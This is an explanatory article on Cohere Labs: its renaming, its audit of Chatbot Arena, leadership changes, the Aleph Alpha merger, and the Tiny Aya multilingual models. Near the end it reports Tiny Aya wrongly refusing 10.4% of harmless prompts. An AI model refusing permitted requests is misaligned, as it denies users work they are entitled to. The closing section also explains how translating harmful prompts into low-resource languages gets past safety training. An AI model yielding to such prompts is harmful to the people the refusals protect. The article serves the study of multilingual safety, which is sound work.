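# Cohere Labs: the 2025 renaming of Cohere For AI and the lab after Sara Hooker

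## What Cohere For AI was, and its renaming in April 2025

Cohere Labs is the research lab of Cohere, a Toronto company that builds large language models and sells them to businesses and governments. From June 2022 until April 2025 the lab was called Cohere For AI, often shortened to C4AI. It publishes machine learning research, releases models that anyone can download, and supports a network of outside volunteers who run their own research projects. Much of its effort has gone into Aya, a series of multilingual datasets and models.

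Aidan Gomez, Ivan Zhang and Nick Frosst founded Cohere in 2019. By September 2025 it had about 450 employees and had raised roughly $1.5 billion, according to BetaKit's *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs*. That is a small sum compared with what its American competitors have raised. In October 2026 Cohere announced the first close of a round meant to raise up to 7 billion Canadian dollars, according to the analyst site Sacra, but it did not disclose how much it had secured.

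### From for.ai to Cohere For AI

The lab grew out of for.ai, a research collaboration that a group of friends, classmates and engineers in several places started in 2017 to connect people beginning AI careers with experienced researchers. According to Cohere Labs' website, Gomez and Zhang were among the founding members. Two years later, they co-founded Cohere. The group returned in June 2022 as Cohere For AI, backed by the company and led by Sara Hooker until she left in 2025.

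Hooker came from Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, where she had worked on making models interpretable, compact, fair and robust as well as accurate. She had also founded Delta Analytics, which connects volunteer data scientists and engineers with non-profits. "This is the lab I wish had existed when I entered the field," she said in the launch announcement (Cohere For AI, 2022). Her complaint was largely that chances to do machine learning research depended on where a person lived. Hooker herself grew up in several African countries, and Fortune (2025) reported, a month before the renaming, that she had attended a middle school in Mozambique that taught only in Portuguese.

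The launch announcement described Cohere For AI as a "non-profit research lab and community". It also directed applicants for research posts to Cohere's recruitment page, so the lab recruited staff through the company from the beginning.

### How the lab worked

Paid research staff did the core work, usually with co-authors at other institutions. The lab worked with more than 20 institutions in its first six months, including Google Research, according to Plushcap's *Exploring the Unknown, Together*, a summary of the lab's review of 2022. Early subjects included the compression of multilingual models and "metadata archaeology", which means inferring which training examples are mislabelled or unusual from how a model learns them.

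The lab also had an open science community, which Cohere Labs now counts at 4,500 members in 150 countries. The community deliberately keeps its entry requirements loose. On Cohere Labs Community, the volunteers' account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, it welcomes students, dropouts, academics, people from industry and people who are "not really sure". Members who want to host a project there must first show that they belong to the community. Work led by the lab's staff is kept in a separate account to distinguish it from volunteer projects.

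Two programmes gave outsiders more tangible support. The Research Scholars Program, begun in 2022, pairs newcomers with the lab's researchers and gives them computing infrastructure. The Research Grant Program, announced in July 2023, supported outside researchers who wanted to use Cohere's models. Its current version, Catalyst Grants, gives academic partners, civic institutions and similar organisations free use of Cohere's API, which lets other software call the company's models. All of the lab's programmes are free. The grants also introduce Cohere's product to researchers who might otherwise have used a competitor's.

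Aya drew on both the staff and the community. It began in June 2023 as an open science initiative, and in February 2024 the lab released a model covering 101 languages, more than 50 of which it described as previously underserved. LabIndex's company directory entry, *Cohere*, gives the number of contributors as more than 3,000. According to posts listed on the Cohere Labs blog, the lab then released Aya 23 (in versions of 8 and 35 billion parameters) in May 2024, Aya Expanse that October, and Aya Vision, which also handles images, in March 2025.

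The lab released its models under different terms. It calls the 101-language model open source. Aya Vision is only open-weight. Anyone may download its trained parameters and use them for research, but the licence forbids commercial use. Rivals therefore could not build products on it, while Cohere served a version to customers through its API.

### The change of name

Cohere For AI became Cohere Labs in April 2025. The lab's website notes the change in one sentence, which gives the month but no reason, and no written explanation from the lab or the company has surfaced elsewhere.

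The effects of the renaming are easiest to see on Hugging Face. Cohere had released Command A, its main model of March 2025, with open weights for non-commercial use. A copy of Cohere's *Model Card for C4AI Command A* from before the renaming credits "Cohere and Cohere For AI" and places the files in an account named CohereForAI. The later page, Cohere Labs' *c4ai-command-a-03-2025*, places the same model under CohereLabs. According to a notice on the company's own account, Cohere has also moved its models and datasets to the CohereLabs account, alongside the lab's. Even blog posts from 2022 now carry the byline "Cohere Labs Team", though their titles still read "Cohere For AI".

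The old label lasted longest in model identifiers, the names developers use in code to call a particular model. Command A kept its "c4ai" prefix after the move. Two smaller Aya models, c4ai-aya-expanse-8b and c4ai-aya-vision-8b, remained available through the company's API until 4 April 2026, when Cohere's *Retirement of Embed v2.0 and Aya Expanse / Vision 8B* (2026) took effect and requests began to fail. Cohere suggested only Command models as replacements. The label also appears in a licence address linked from a later Arabic model on Hugging Face, and in a copy of Cohere's *Newsroom*, where a portrait of Hooker is captioned "Head of c4ai".

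All of these changes were in name only. Hooker still led the lab when it was renamed, and the community and the scholars' programme continued. On Hugging Face, Cohere Labs' *Exploring the unknown, together* still described a "non-profit research lab" under the new name.

### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

On 29 April 2025, the lab's researchers and their co-authors published an audit of Chatbot Arena, then the most influential public ranking of language models. Students at the University of California, Berkeley, had launched the Arena in May 2023. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns millions of these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from match results. Each model *i* gets a strength π*ᵢ*, and the probability that it beats model *j* is π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*). The site fits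 the strengths that best account for the votes.

The audit grew out of a complaint to the organisers of Chatbot Arena. After the lab entered Aya Expanse in October 2024, its researchers noticed that the site was showing the model to visitors less often than proprietary models. They wrote to the organisers in November and learned during the exchange that some companies were testing several unreleased variants at once. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) draws on records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the records were public, but to find the unreleased models, the team collected 5,800 battles from the live site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. If a model consistently named one company, the team attributed it to that company. The paper acknowledges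 that this method can misattribute some models.

Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google, though the lab corrected its Google figures after publication. Providers could publish the score of the variant they chose to release and keep the others private. Singh and colleagues argue that this breaks an assumption of the ranking method, which treats the published score as an ordinary score rather than the highest of several. Because measured scores depend partly on luck in the votes, the highest of *N* scores is expected to exceed the score of a single submission, E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂*ₙ*)] > E[β̂*ₖ*], even if all *N* variants are equally good.

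The paper's simulations give inconsistent estimates of the effect's size, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. More draws from the same distribution cannot lower the expected maximum, so either the simulations used different set-ups or at least one figure is wrong. In a live test, the team submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B without telling the organisers that they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different candidate versions of Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

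Private testing also brings in data, because a provider that serves its model through its own API sees every prompt that visitors send it. The team estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data on the site and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models combined had received 29.7%. Some of the gap came from how often the site showed each model. At their peak, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in 34% of a day's battles, while the maximum for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. Removals also contributed to the gap, as the site listed 47 models as retired, but the team found 205 whose appearances had fallen to nearly zero, and open models were somewhat more likely than proprietary ones to be among them.

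To measure the effect of training on Chatbot Arena data, the team trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model that differed only in the share of that data in their training mix. It compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from the site, using an OpenAI model as the judge. It also ran MMLU, a test of general knowledge, as a check.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
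|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by a relative 112%, but general knowledge did not improve. One likely reason is that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

LMArena, the company that the ranking's organisers had formed that April, disputed much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the charge of a hidden policy, saying that the rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. The company estimated the real advantage from picking the best score at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. An unsigned technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, gives the statistical argument in more detail. It argues that the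 size of the simulated gain depends on how much spread in scores the simulation assumes, and that the simulation fails to separate luck in the votes from real differences between variants. According to the note, the effect of luck fades while real differences persist, but helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job.

LMArena has the stronger argument about luck. The two identical copies of Aya Vision were 17 points apart, with margins of error of around 20 points each, so chance alone would explain the gap. LMArena was also right that the 112% gain was measured on ArenaHard by an automated judge, with no human votes. Singh and colleagues defend ArenaHard by citing its 98.6% correlation with the human ranking, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for one trained on material from the same source as ArenaHard. LMArena also disputed a figure of 8.8% for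 open models and gave 40.9% instead, but most of that difference is a matter of definition. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and adding the paper's open-weight share brings the total to 38.6%.

The objection about access is stronger. A company that can test ten different variants on the site's visitors can rank higher than one that doesn't know about the option and has to guess which of its candidates they will like. This can happen even if the first company's models are weaker on average, and more votes won't correct it. The audit found no private models from academic labs. The software developer Simon Willison thought LMArena's first public reply had skipped this point, since a company that can test dozens of models and quietly drop the low scores has a strong incentive to optimize for the ranking. LMArena promised to state that all providers may test several variants, to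 mark retired models, and to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in if the provider had tested more than ten models in parallel. None of these changes would require a company to publish the scores it discarded, which was the paper's first recommendation.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* later appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Its abstract there keeps the main numbers but no longer names Meta, Google or OpenAI, and refers instead to "one provider" with 27 variants.

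Cohere competed in the ranking, as Singh and colleagues state in the paper. Eight of the 13 authors worked for the company or the lab, as Hemmadi (2025) noted in *Tech firms are gaming the most popular ranking of AI models*, and Command A ranked 19th at the time. Several of the proposed reforms, such as showing open-weight models more often, would have helped Cohere's entries. Cohere had also tested some models privately. Singh and colleagues report four variants, all submitted for the study, while LMArena counted nine since January 2025, more than it had run for OpenAI or xAI. The counts may differ because LMArena included models on its separate vision ranking.

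That interest is a reason to check the paper's claims. The central one holds up, since LMArena's point-by-point reply did not dispute the 27 Meta variants. But the lab was hardly independent of Cohere in this audit, which relied on company resources that an academic group would not have had: 197,217 conversations that Chatbot Arena had sent to Cohere's API, a base model from Cohere's Command family and a proprietary Cohere training set.

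## The change of leadership in 2025 and the lab's ties to the company

### Departures and appointments

On 11 August 2025, Sara Hooker announced that she would leave Cohere in September. On 14 August, the company announced a US$500 million funding round at a valuation of US$6.8 billion and named Joelle Pineau to the new post of chief AI officer. Pineau, a professor at McGill University in Montreal, had spent nearly eight years at Meta, where she had most recently led the Fundamental AI Research (FAIR) labs. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Cohere lands ex-Meta AI star Joelle Pineau* that she would also oversee Cohere Labs.

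Cohere made several other executive changes that month. Francois Chadwick, formerly of Uber, became its first chief financial officer. The company presented him alongside Pineau in its funding announcement, which the investor PSP Investments republished as *Cohere raises $500M at $6.8B valuation*. Phil Blunsom moved from chief scientist to chief technology officer after Saurabh Baji left that post. A few weeks later the president, Martin Kon, stepped down to become an adviser but kept his seat on the board, according to BetaKit's *Cohere president Martin Kon stepping down, remains “key member” of the team*. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, reported that the funding round had grown to US$600 million by the time it closed in September.

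In early September Cohere promoted Marzieh Fadaee to head of the lab. She had led language research at Zeta Alpha, a Dutch start-up, before joining Cohere in early 2023, and had been a staff research scientist at the lab since January 2025. BetaKit reported that Hooker stayed through September to oversee applications to the Research Scholars Program.

By 7 October, Hooker had founded Adaption Labs, based in San Francisco, with Sudip Roy, who had been Cohere's senior director of inference, the work of running trained models for users. Hemmadi (2025) reports in *Former Cohere executives launch startup Adaption Labs* that both had worked from Cohere's California office and left in September. Hooker is now chief executive of Adaption Labs.

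Neither BetaKit nor The Logic quoted Hooker giving a reason for leaving. Her posts that October were about the new company, which she said would lead in "extremely efficient adaptation", meaning AI that changes as people use it. Roy wrote that future systems should adapt without the cost of gradient-based methods, the usual way of training a model by adjusting its parameters step by step to reduce its errors. Some of the new company's job postings mentioned "severe compute budgets", according to BetaKit's *Ex-Cohere execs Sara Hooker and Sudip Roy unveil new AI startup*. The company continues Hooker's earlier work on efficient models at Google and at the lab. That doesn't establish why she left, and none of her quoted remarks link her departure to Pineau's arrival, which came three days after Hooker announced she was leaving.

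### Who answers to whom

Fadaee runs the lab, and Pineau oversees it along with the company's research and product work. Accounts of Pineau's product duties vary. Hemmadi wrote that she led research and advised on new products, while BetaKit reported that she directed product development as well as research. In early 2026 the podcast Pioneers of AI described her job as overseeing "product strategy and Cohere Labs". She still held the post in May 2026.

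The lab had close ties to company management before Pineau came. Hooker was a vice-president of research at Cohere and head of the lab. Zeff (2025), in *Cohere hires long-time Meta research head Joelle Pineau*, credited Hooker with helping to build the company's research programme and treated replacing her as one of Pineau's first problems. The 2025 changes added an executive responsible for both the lab and the products. Fadaee had also held a less senior position than Hooker's before taking over the lab, and BetaKit did not mention a vice-presidency when it reported her promotion. The lab's head may therefore have less influence in the company than before, though a title is weak evidence of that.

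### What Pineau and Fadaee wanted from research

Pineau told Zeff that she wanted to focus more of Cohere's research on North, the company's platform for building and running agents inside a customer's own systems. An agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. She wanted to find ways to develop agents in private and secure settings, create benchmarks for them, and explore how networks of agents interact. She expected much shorter schedules and more contact with customers than at FAIR, where she had overseen projects that took from 18 months to ten years. She told Hemmadi that the research team would use feedback from early North installations to improve the models. By then Cohere had sold customized versions of North to the bank RBC and the telecom companies Bell and STC Group, among others.

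These aims show what the person who oversees the lab considers useful, though she was describing the whole company's research rather than setting out a programme for the lab.

Fadaee described the lab's purpose differently when she announced her promotion. She wrote that it was about "advancing open science, tackling fundamental research questions, and sharing knowledge broadly", and that "the pleasure of finding things out" would guide it. She said she looked forward to writing the lab's "next chapter" with Pineau. She did not mention North or customers. BetaKit asked Cohere about its strategy for the lab but had received no reply when it published.

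Pineau's interest in interacting agents looks more like fundamental research than the rest of her agenda. She said on Pioneers of AI that developers tend to build an agent as if it would be the only one in an unchanging world, but that when many agents are at work, they begin to negotiate and hand off tasks to each other. As an example of what can go wrong, she described a group of Waymo's driverless taxis stuck in a parking lot, each reacting to the others in a loop that none could leave. She was speaking just after the release of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people had used to create about 150,000 agents within days, by the last count she had seen. She had been looking for a way to study such systems at scale and hoped to learn what social norms agents would need.

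Pineau advised choosing benchmark tasks with testable conditions for when the work is finished and when it is done well. Cohere uses some benchmarks only to check that a new model hasn't become worse, and others, from outside researchers or customers, to drive progress. It also asks people to compare models directly. Pineau warned against fitting models too closely to customers' tests, because the models would become less general. This risk gives the company a commercial reason to keep doing research that no customer has ordered.

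She used Aya to make a similar point. She said the work began because researchers wanted more people to have access to language models, not because the revenue team had asked for a Korean model. The researchers assembled the data with a large outside community. Cohere later found that strong models in the local language helped it in Korea and Japan. This is probably the best argument for leaving the lab alone, though it relies on what the company eventually gained from the lab's freedom.

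In May 2026 Pineau told the news agency AFP that some people had "essentially made people scared of AI" when they could have been working on "the real risks", according to The Star's *Canada's Cohere embraces 'low drama' amid AI giant tumult*. She said these risks include workforce disruption, data privacy and the security of infrastructure. She called workers' fears for their livelihoods "completely legitimate questions". She also said the company spends little time discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence, and quoted its slogan, "ROI over AGI" (ROI is return on investment).

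Her list matches the concerns of banks, hospitals and governments, which are Cohere's customers. It leaves out the possibility that a model will pursue aims its developers did not intend. Yet on the podcast a few months earlier she had talked at length about malicious instructions hidden in an agent's input, and about agents behaving in ways nobody had planned. She seems to object more to speculation about AGI than to research into how AI systems misbehave. She also argued for releasing models "early and often", because testers inside a company cannot foresee every misuse and wide use exposes problems sooner. But a developer can't recall a model's parameters once people have downloaded them.

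### The "non-profit" label

The lab described itself as "non-profit" from its launch in 2022. In mid-2025 its main web page still opened with "Cohere's non-profit research lab". By December 2025 Cohere Labs had replaced this with a new text, *Shaping the frontier of ML research*, which did not use the word "non-profit". The lab's mission was now "Changing where, how, and by whom breakthroughs happen".

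Later descriptions also dropped the word "non-profit". In a July 2026 advertisement for a research scientist, Cohere (2026) called the lab its "dedicated research arm". The menu above the lab's list of publications, Cohere Labs' *Research Papers*, used a similar phrase in November 2026. On Hugging Face, Cohere Labs kept its old introduction almost unchanged but cut "non-profit" from the first sentence.

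| Date | Where the text appeared | Description of the lab |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Launch announcement | "non-profit research lab and community" |
| June 2025 | Lab's main page | "Cohere's non-profit research lab" |
| December 2025 | Lab's main page | No "non-profit"; new mission statement |
| July 2026 | Job advertisement | "the dedicated research arm of Cohere" |
| September 2026 | Hugging Face | "Cohere's research lab" |
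| November 2026 | Menu of Cohere's website | "Cohere's ML research lab" |

The evidence doesn't support crediting Pineau with the new mission. The lab replaced the text at some point between June and December 2025, possibly before she arrived, and its central phrase, about breakthroughs that change "where, how and by whom research is done", was already on the mid-2025 page. The edit on Hugging Face is better evidence about the label, because somebody removed one word and left the sentences around it unchanged. Cohere has not explained the removal.

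The word "non-profit" probably never referred to a separate legal entity. In ordinary legal use, a non-profit is an organization that may not distribute its surplus to owners. The lab's mid-2025 page mentions no such corporation, board or charity registration, and its possessive, "Cohere's", suggests that the lab was part of the company. The lab recruited through the company from the start, and the 2026 advertisement offers the benefits of "Full-Time Employees at Cohere", including pension contributions and six weeks of paid holiday. Journalists who repeated the label in 2025 also used terms for part of a company. Hemmadi wrote of a "non-profit arm" and BetaKit of a "non-profit research division".

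On this evidence, "non-profit" described how the lab worked. It charged nothing for its programmes and did not sell its research, but the company could still profit from the results, as it did when Aya helped it in Korea and Japan. Dropping the label therefore made the lab's description of itself more accurate, and there is no sign that it changed the lab's legal position.

### Publishing, licences and access

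The job advertisement is the clearest statement of what the lab's researchers may do. Cohere promises an "independent, high-impact research agenda" and the freedom to "publish your findings openly". The company suggests subjects such as efficiency, reasoning, agents and collaboration between people and AI, and is particularly interested in work on how machine learning affects society. Several of these overlap with Pineau's interests. Because the advertisement was written to recruit, it is evidence of policy but offers little evidence of what happens when a researcher and a product manager disagree.

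The lab has continued to publish, and its papers page lists five items dated October 2026, on subjects from safety in African languages to teams of coding agents. Volunteers also still choose their own questions, and at least one of their projects has no obvious commercial motive. Abdelrahman Zayed, in Canada, wanted to know whether biased language models also show bias in the reasoning steps they write before an answer. He found collaborators in the United States, India and Egypt through the community. The group tested five models and found only a low correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the output, and the Conference on Language Modeling accepted the paper in 2025, according to Cohere Labs' *Open Science Community*.

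None of this is a strong test of the lab's independence. The audit of Chatbot Arena, which the lab still featured on its main page in December 2025, criticized a ranking in which Cohere's rivals did well. A paper that damaged sales of Cohere's own models would be better evidence.

Readers may also find it hard to tell the lab's work from the company's, because the lab's name on an item does not prove that the lab made it. Cohere says the papers page holds work by the "Cohere Labs team and Technical Staff at Cohere". The page lists a September 2026 report on North Small Translate, a commercial translation model, alongside the lab's academic papers. The lab's Hugging Face account also hosts that model, a coding model called North Mini Code, and demonstrations of the company's tools for reading documents and transcribing Arabic speech.

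The company also has control through licences. On its December 2025 page the lab spoke of "releasing all of our research and models to the public", but public release can mean several things. On Pioneers of AI, Pineau distinguished open-source work, which comes with the code and data that others need to reproduce it, from open-weight releases, which may contain only the trained parameters for people to run and adapt. The licence may also rule out commercial use, as Aya Vision's does, which serves researchers well enough and protects Cohere's sales. Pineau said that Cohere's record of sharing, in which she included the Command models as well as the lab's results, was one of the things that had drawn her to the company.

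The terms of the lab's grants changed in the second half of 2025. In the middle of the year they offered "subsidized access to the Cohere API", mainly to academics planning peer-reviewed work. By December they were called Catalyst Grants, and they offered free access and were open to civic institutions too. One recent recipient is Lemy, a Toronto non-profit's tool that helps frontline workers find housing, food and employment services. The grants cover only Cohere's models, so a recipient can't use one for a better or cheaper model from another company. A project built on the API also depends on what Cohere keeps running.

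That dependence can affect people who use the lab's models. When Cohere retired Aya Expanse 8B and Aya Vision 8B in April 2026, anyone whose software called them through the API had to change it. Researchers could not repeat an earlier experiment with the Command models that Cohere suggested instead, because a different model gives different results. Cohere did not suggest Tiny Aya, the lab's newer family of small multilingual models.

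In the same notice, Cohere withdrew three of its own older embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search, and it did not retire the larger Aya versions of 32 billion parameters. The retirement should therefore not be read as a judgement on the lab. People who had downloaded the parameters could keep running the lab's retired models themselves, so the open-weight releases gave researchers protection from the company's decision that API access could not.

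The community now also helps Cohere with recruitment and publicity. In a post of 4 December 2026, Cohere profiled Irem Ergun, who joined the lab's community about four years earlier and now works at the company on reinforcement learning, a way of training models by reward. In the same post, Cohere presents the grants and the open models as evidence of its own openness, in contrast to "AI cartels". The menu on the post's page no longer lists the Research Scholars Program, which was still there in November. The programme may only be between rounds of applications, and Cohere has not announced its end.

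### The merger with Aleph Alpha

Cohere also announced a plan on 24 April 2026 to combine with Aleph Alpha, a German company that has its own researchers and supplies AI to governments and regulated industries. The companies of Schwarz Group, a large German retailer and Aleph Alpha shareholder, committed €500 million in financing, according to Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026). The plan's selling point is "sovereign AI", systems that let a country or company keep control of its data and technology without relying on American or Chinese suppliers.

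Cohere is much larger than Aleph Alpha, though the companies present the deal as a merger of partners. Cohere's shareholders would own 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's would own 10%, according to The Logic, which cited the German newspaper Handelsblatt. In mid-2024, Aleph Alpha stopped competing in foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on. It still does technical research, which Deutscher (2026) describes in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*. Recent results include a software library that can double the speed at which language models run and a method of reducing false statements when a model answers from documents it has looked up. Both are closer to business customers' needs than most of what Cohere Labs publishes.

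The two companies signed a definitive agreement on 16 September 2026. Cohere said the combined company would keep its name, employ more than 1,000 people and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. The deal still needed final regulatory approval, and the companies expected to complete it before the end of the year. By early December, Cohere had not announced that the deal had closed.

The published plan is to keep Aleph Alpha's office in Heidelberg as a research centre. Cohere has not said how the centre would relate to Cohere Labs, whether the two would share staff, or whether Heidelberg's researchers would publish on similar terms.

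According to BetaKit's *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (2026), Aleph Alpha's co-founder, Samuel Weinbach, will become Cohere's chief research officer when the deal closes. His appointment could matter more to the lab than the office. Pineau's role already includes the company's research, and the companies have not said how she and Weinbach would divide it. Fadaee could keep reporting to Pineau, or the lab could move under Weinbach with the rest of research.

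New investors have attached conditions to their money. The Canadian government agreed to put up to US$1.14 billion into the funding round Cohere announced in October 2026, according to Dina's *'Frontier fatalism'* (2026). Cohere plans to keep its headquarters in Canada and to invest about US$1.2 billion in computing infrastructure there by 2030. Neither plan concerns the lab's budget or its freedom to publish.

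## Multilingual models and multilingual safety after Hooker

The first Aya release after Hooker left was Tiny Aya, a family of small language models. Cohere launched it at the India AI Summit in February 2026, as Gülen (2026) reported in *Cohere launches Tiny Aya multilingual AI models for 70+ languages*, and a technical report followed in March. In that report, *Tiny Aya*, Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues (2026) say the models cover 70 languages, but their table by region lists only 67. Each model has 3.35 billion parameters and is small enough to run on a phone.

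Adding languages to a model of fixed size tends to make it worse at each one, because they compete for the same parameters. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. A bigger model helps, but fewer people can afford to run it. The Tiny Aya team kept the model small and tried to even out its performance across languages by controlling the data.

Hooker is one of the report's 26 authors. It lists her under Cohere Labs with the footnote "Now at Adaption Labs", so her contribution presumably dates from before the end of September 2025, though it's unclear how far the project had got by then. She had also co-written *One Tokenizer to Rule Them All* (2025), whose method the team used, and the credit may partly reflect that earlier research. Either way, Tiny Aya is weak evidence of what the lab would choose to do without her. It was also a joint project with the company. Fourteen authors,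 including Pineau and all three of Cohere's founders, list Cohere as their affiliation, and twelve list the lab.

### Building Tiny Aya

The team began with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the short pieces, or tokens, that a model reads. A tokenizer trained mostly on English splits Khmer or Telugu into many tiny fragments, which slows the model down and uses up its limited input. To prevent this, the team gave each language *i* the following share of the tokenizer's training text:

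*wᵢ* = (*wᵢᵈ* · *wᵢᵇ*) / Σ*ₙ* (*wₙᵈ* · *wₙᵇ*)

Here *wᵈ* is a weight based on how much data the language has, and *wᵇ* is a weight for its "bucket", a group of languages with the same family and script. The second weight keeps the languages with the most text from taking up most of the 262,000-token vocabulary. In most scripts, the resulting tokenizer needed fewer tokens per character than those of comparable models.

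The team then used 256 Nvidia H100 chips to pretrain the model, teaching it to predict text from 6 trillion tokens of public and proprietary data, including computer code. Towards the end, the team gave more weight to its best data and added examples of instructions with answers in all 70 languages. The resulting model was Tiny Aya Base.

The team needed many more such examples to turn the base model into an assistant, but these barely exist in languages such as Wolof or Lao, so it made them. It translated existing prompts with Cohere's Command A Translate or the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whichever did better in a given language. It rewrote some of the prompts to sound more natural, refer to local life or pose a harder task. For part of the data, three larger models (Command A, DeepSeek-V3 and Google's Gemma 3 27B) then each answered the prompt in the target language, and Command A combined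 the best parts of their answers into one.

The team used this material to fine-tune four versions of the model. One, the basis of Tiny Aya Global, learned from every region. The other three became the regional variants:

- Tiny Aya Earth, for Africa and West Asia
- Tiny Aya Fire, for South Asia
- Tiny Aya Water, for Europe and the Asia-Pacific region

English remained the largest single language in every mix. The team made no variant for the Americas because it covered none of the region's indigenous languages.

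Regional training made a model better at its region's languages but could make it less safe and less reliable at following instructions. The last step, merging, was meant to recover these losses. Since all the versions share one architecture and tokenizer, the team could combine a regional model with the global one parameter by parameter, without further training. The simplest of the three methods it tried takes a weighted average of each parameter, θ = (1 − λ)θ_global + λθ_region, where a larger λ gives the regional model more weight. The team made several candidates for each region and picked the one with the best average across the region's languages, while also checking its weakest language and its safety.

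### Results and limits

Salamanca and colleagues compared Tiny Aya Global with other open-weight models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. The table shows three of these, from Google (Gemma) and the Chinese company Alibaba (Qwen). Qwen3.5 came out a few weeks after Tiny Aya.

| Test | Tiny Aya Global | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended answers, 66 languages | 86.9 | 77.6 | 67.3 | 81.1 |
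| Translation, 55 languages | 46.0 | 41.9 | 32.9 | 40.1 |
| School mathematics, 35 languages | 52.8 | 55.4 | 60.9 | 62.5 |
| School mathematics, African languages only | 39.2 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 20.9 |
| General knowledge, 42 languages | 44.9 | 45.3 | 49.3 | 54.8 |

Tiny Aya writes and translates better than its rivals but scores lower on knowledge and mathematics, except in African languages, where it leads by a wide margin. Its scores also vary less across languages, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points on the open-ended test, against 24.9 for Gemma. The regional variants improved translation most, beating the global model by an average of 5.5 points in South Asia but only 1.7 in Africa.

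*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026), an outside evaluation, was less favourable. It compares Tiny Aya with models of up to 9 billion parameters and reports that Tiny Aya strongly favours the best-resourced languages and does poorly on low- and mid-resource ones, which is nearly the opposite of what the lab intended. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since some of the other models were more than twice as large and the test includes languages, such as Abkhaz, that Tiny Aya was not meant to cover. Still, the claim that Tiny Aya performs evenly across languages seems safest for the languages the lab chose and the tasks it trained for.

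The report describes several other weaknesses. Tiny Aya translates less well than its rivals into Thai and some major European languages. It usually answers questions about culture better when the prompt is in English, even if the question concerns another country. Many of the tests were machine translations, and AI models graded the open-ended answers.

The models run on ordinary phones. A version compressed to 2.14 gigabytes generated about 32 tokens a second on an iPhone 17 Pro and lost 1.4 points on the open-ended test. The team got about 10 tokens a second on an iPhone 13.

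Cohere Labs released the models as open weights under a non-commercial licence (CC-BY-NC), as it had with Aya Vision, together with its own acceptable use policy. Others have built on them. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers extended Tiny Aya Base's input from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, then trained it to reason in the user's language. The lab's own reasoning version instead reasons in English for prompts in 44 other languages, according to Cohere Labs' *Model Card for Tiny Aya En-Thinker*. A community project, Cohere Labs' *Tiny Aya Vision*, adds image input and tests whether merging, which had helped the larger Aya Vision, also helps a model this small.

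### Why English safety training can fail in other languages

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it on examples of good refusals, or by rewarding answers that people judge safer. Most of these examples are in English. The model learns to refuse certain kinds of request, but if it handles Zulu poorly, it may not refuse the same request in Zulu. People have exploited this by translating harmful prompts into languages that the safety training barely covered.

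Translating safety training data does not always make a model safer. In *The Language Barrier* (2024), researchers translated a standard set of safety examples into several languages and trained a model on them. Training in high-resource languages made the model less harmful and better at following instructions, but training in low-resource languages brought little or no improvement. *MPO* (2025) uses a more direct measure, the "reward gap", which is roughly how strongly a model favours a safe answer over an unsafe one. Across three models and six languages, the gap was markedly smaller in the lower-resource languages.

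Salamanca and colleagues had more success. Their models were safest in a language when the fine-tuning data included safe examples in that language. The two findings are compatible if safety examples only help once a model is reasonably proficient in the language. Tiny Aya's pretraining data included all of its languages, with extra weight for the rarer ones.

The lab had worked on multilingual safety while Hooker was still in charge. She co-wrote *Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024), a primer for policymakers, and *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025). Two days after the second paper came out, three of the lab's researchers and two outside co-authors, but not Hooker, posted a survey of the whole field.

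*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviews nearly 300 safety publications from 2020 to 2024, drawn from the main conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the leading society for language-processing research. English dominated, and its lead over other languages was growing. Researchers paid little attention even to other languages with plenty of data, and seldom studied any of them alone. Researchers studying English often didn't name the language in their papers, as if their results held for all languages. The survey proposes research on evaluation, training data and the transfer of safety between languages. It excludes other machine learning conferences and companies' private testing, so it describes research in one field and can't show how safe deployed models are.

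Tiny Aya did well on this measure in the lab's own tests. On MultiJail, a set of unsafe prompts in ten languages, Tiny Aya Global gave safe responses 91.1% of the time on average and 87.0% in its worst language. Qwen3 4B averaged 85.8%, but its safe rate in Swahili was below 2%, mostly because its responses were invalid. Tiny Aya was also more cautious than its rivals, refusing 10.4% of harmless English prompts that sounded dangerous, compared with 3.6% for Gemma.

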